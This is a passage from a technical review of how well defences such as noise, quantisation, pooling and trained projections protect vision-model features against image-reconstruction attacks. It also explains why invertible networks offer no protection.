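| Athanasiou and colleagues | Trained projection | DreamSim 0.21 / 0.80 | 83.4% / 82.8% (scenes) | yes |
| Athanasiou and colleagues | Trained projection | DreamSim 0.32 / 0.39 | 79.2% / 76.3% (questions) | yes |

The undefended DreamSim distances differ because the tests differ, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

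Adding noise protected images poorly in both studies. Zhou and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation one-tenth that of the features, and most codes remained readable. Athanasiou and colleagues found that reconstructions became much worse only when the noise was strong enough to ruin the classifier, and a retrained attacker might have done better than the one they used.

Rounding, or quantisation, also leaves a lot of information in the features. In *Quantized-TinyLLaVA*, Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rounded the features that a small vision-language model sends to a server. Their method, at 2 bits per number, lowered the average score on five benchmarks only from 53.9 to 52.7. Decoders trained on the rounded features had a higher reconstruction error than decoders trained on the original ones, and the example picture was heavily blurred. But those error curves and that one example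 are the only evidence for privacy. The features contain 27 × 27 × 1,280 numbers, which take up about 233 kilobytes even at 2 bits each, more than enough for a detailed compressed photograph. Another rounding method revealed more detail in the same comparison, so the protection depends on both the rounding method and the number of bits.

Pooling was the only defence that stopped Zhou and colleagues' attack completely. It halved the height and width of Gemma4's token grid, which merged the strokes of neighbouring characters. Keeping the full grid but cutting the numbers per token by 70% left a similar total amount of data, yet 16 of 24 codes remained readable. Pooling would probably also make small text harder for the model itself to read.

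Athanasiou and colleagues trained a small projection network to alter CLIP features so that a diffusion-based attacker reconstructs images from them poorly while a classifier still works. On scene classification, this lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. In a vision-language model, the same approach gave much less protection and reduced performance most on tasks that need fine detail, such as counting and reading text. A more aggressive version raised the DreamSim distance to 0.62 but lowered the score on one general benchmark from 33.8 to 27.8.

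Athanasiou and colleagues also tried a plain convolutional decoder on the scene features. Protecting the features raised its DreamSim distance only from 0.36 to 0.45 and lowered its PSNR only from 14.4 to 13.8 dB. On protected features, its reconstructions were closer to the originals on both measures than those of the retrained diffusion attacker, which scored 0.80 and 11.0 dB. A defence trained against one kind of decoder may therefore look stronger than it is.

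They correctly argue that no attacker can recover more than the protected features contain, but this does not show that the projection removed any information. The projection computes x + f(x), as an i-ResNet block does. If f's Lipschitz constant happened to be within i-ResNet's limit, someone with the projection's weights could undo it completely. The identity defence in *From Measurement to Mitigation* does remove information, because it deletes the directions along which different people's average embeddings differ. Information about identity could still remain in the other directions, and the defence is no use for a system that has to recognise people.

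Older defences reduce leakage but don't stop it. Ren and colleagues tested their attack on an early ResNet-50 layer protected either by DISCO, which suppresses part of the features, or by noise combined with NoPeek, a training method that restricts leakage. The share of reconstructions with a recognisable class fell from 71.3% without a defence to 59.0% with DISCO and 62.2% with noise and NoPeek.

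### Why an invertible network offers no protection

With an exactly invertible network such as i-RevNet, an attacker who has the weights and the features entering the final stage can run the layers backwards and recover the original image. This requires no prior to fill in missing detail, so it recovers a random access code as reliably as a familiar face. The class scores alone reveal much less, but in a fully invertible network, the logits and nuisance variables together are enough to recover the image exactly.

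Keeping the weights secret helps only if nobody can extract them from a device or query the encoder often enough to train a decoder. Rounding the features can make the exact inverse fail while leaving the image recoverable. In the earlier two-pixel example, rounding changed the code (10, −0.06) to (10, −0.1), and the exact inverse returned (0,10) instead of (2,8). But an attacker who knows that the only natural images with this sum are (2,8) and (8,2) can still choose correctly, because their exact codes end in −0.06 and 0.06, and −0.1 is closer to the first. Training a network to have a more stable inverse weakens such defences further, because the inverse then magnifies the added errors less.
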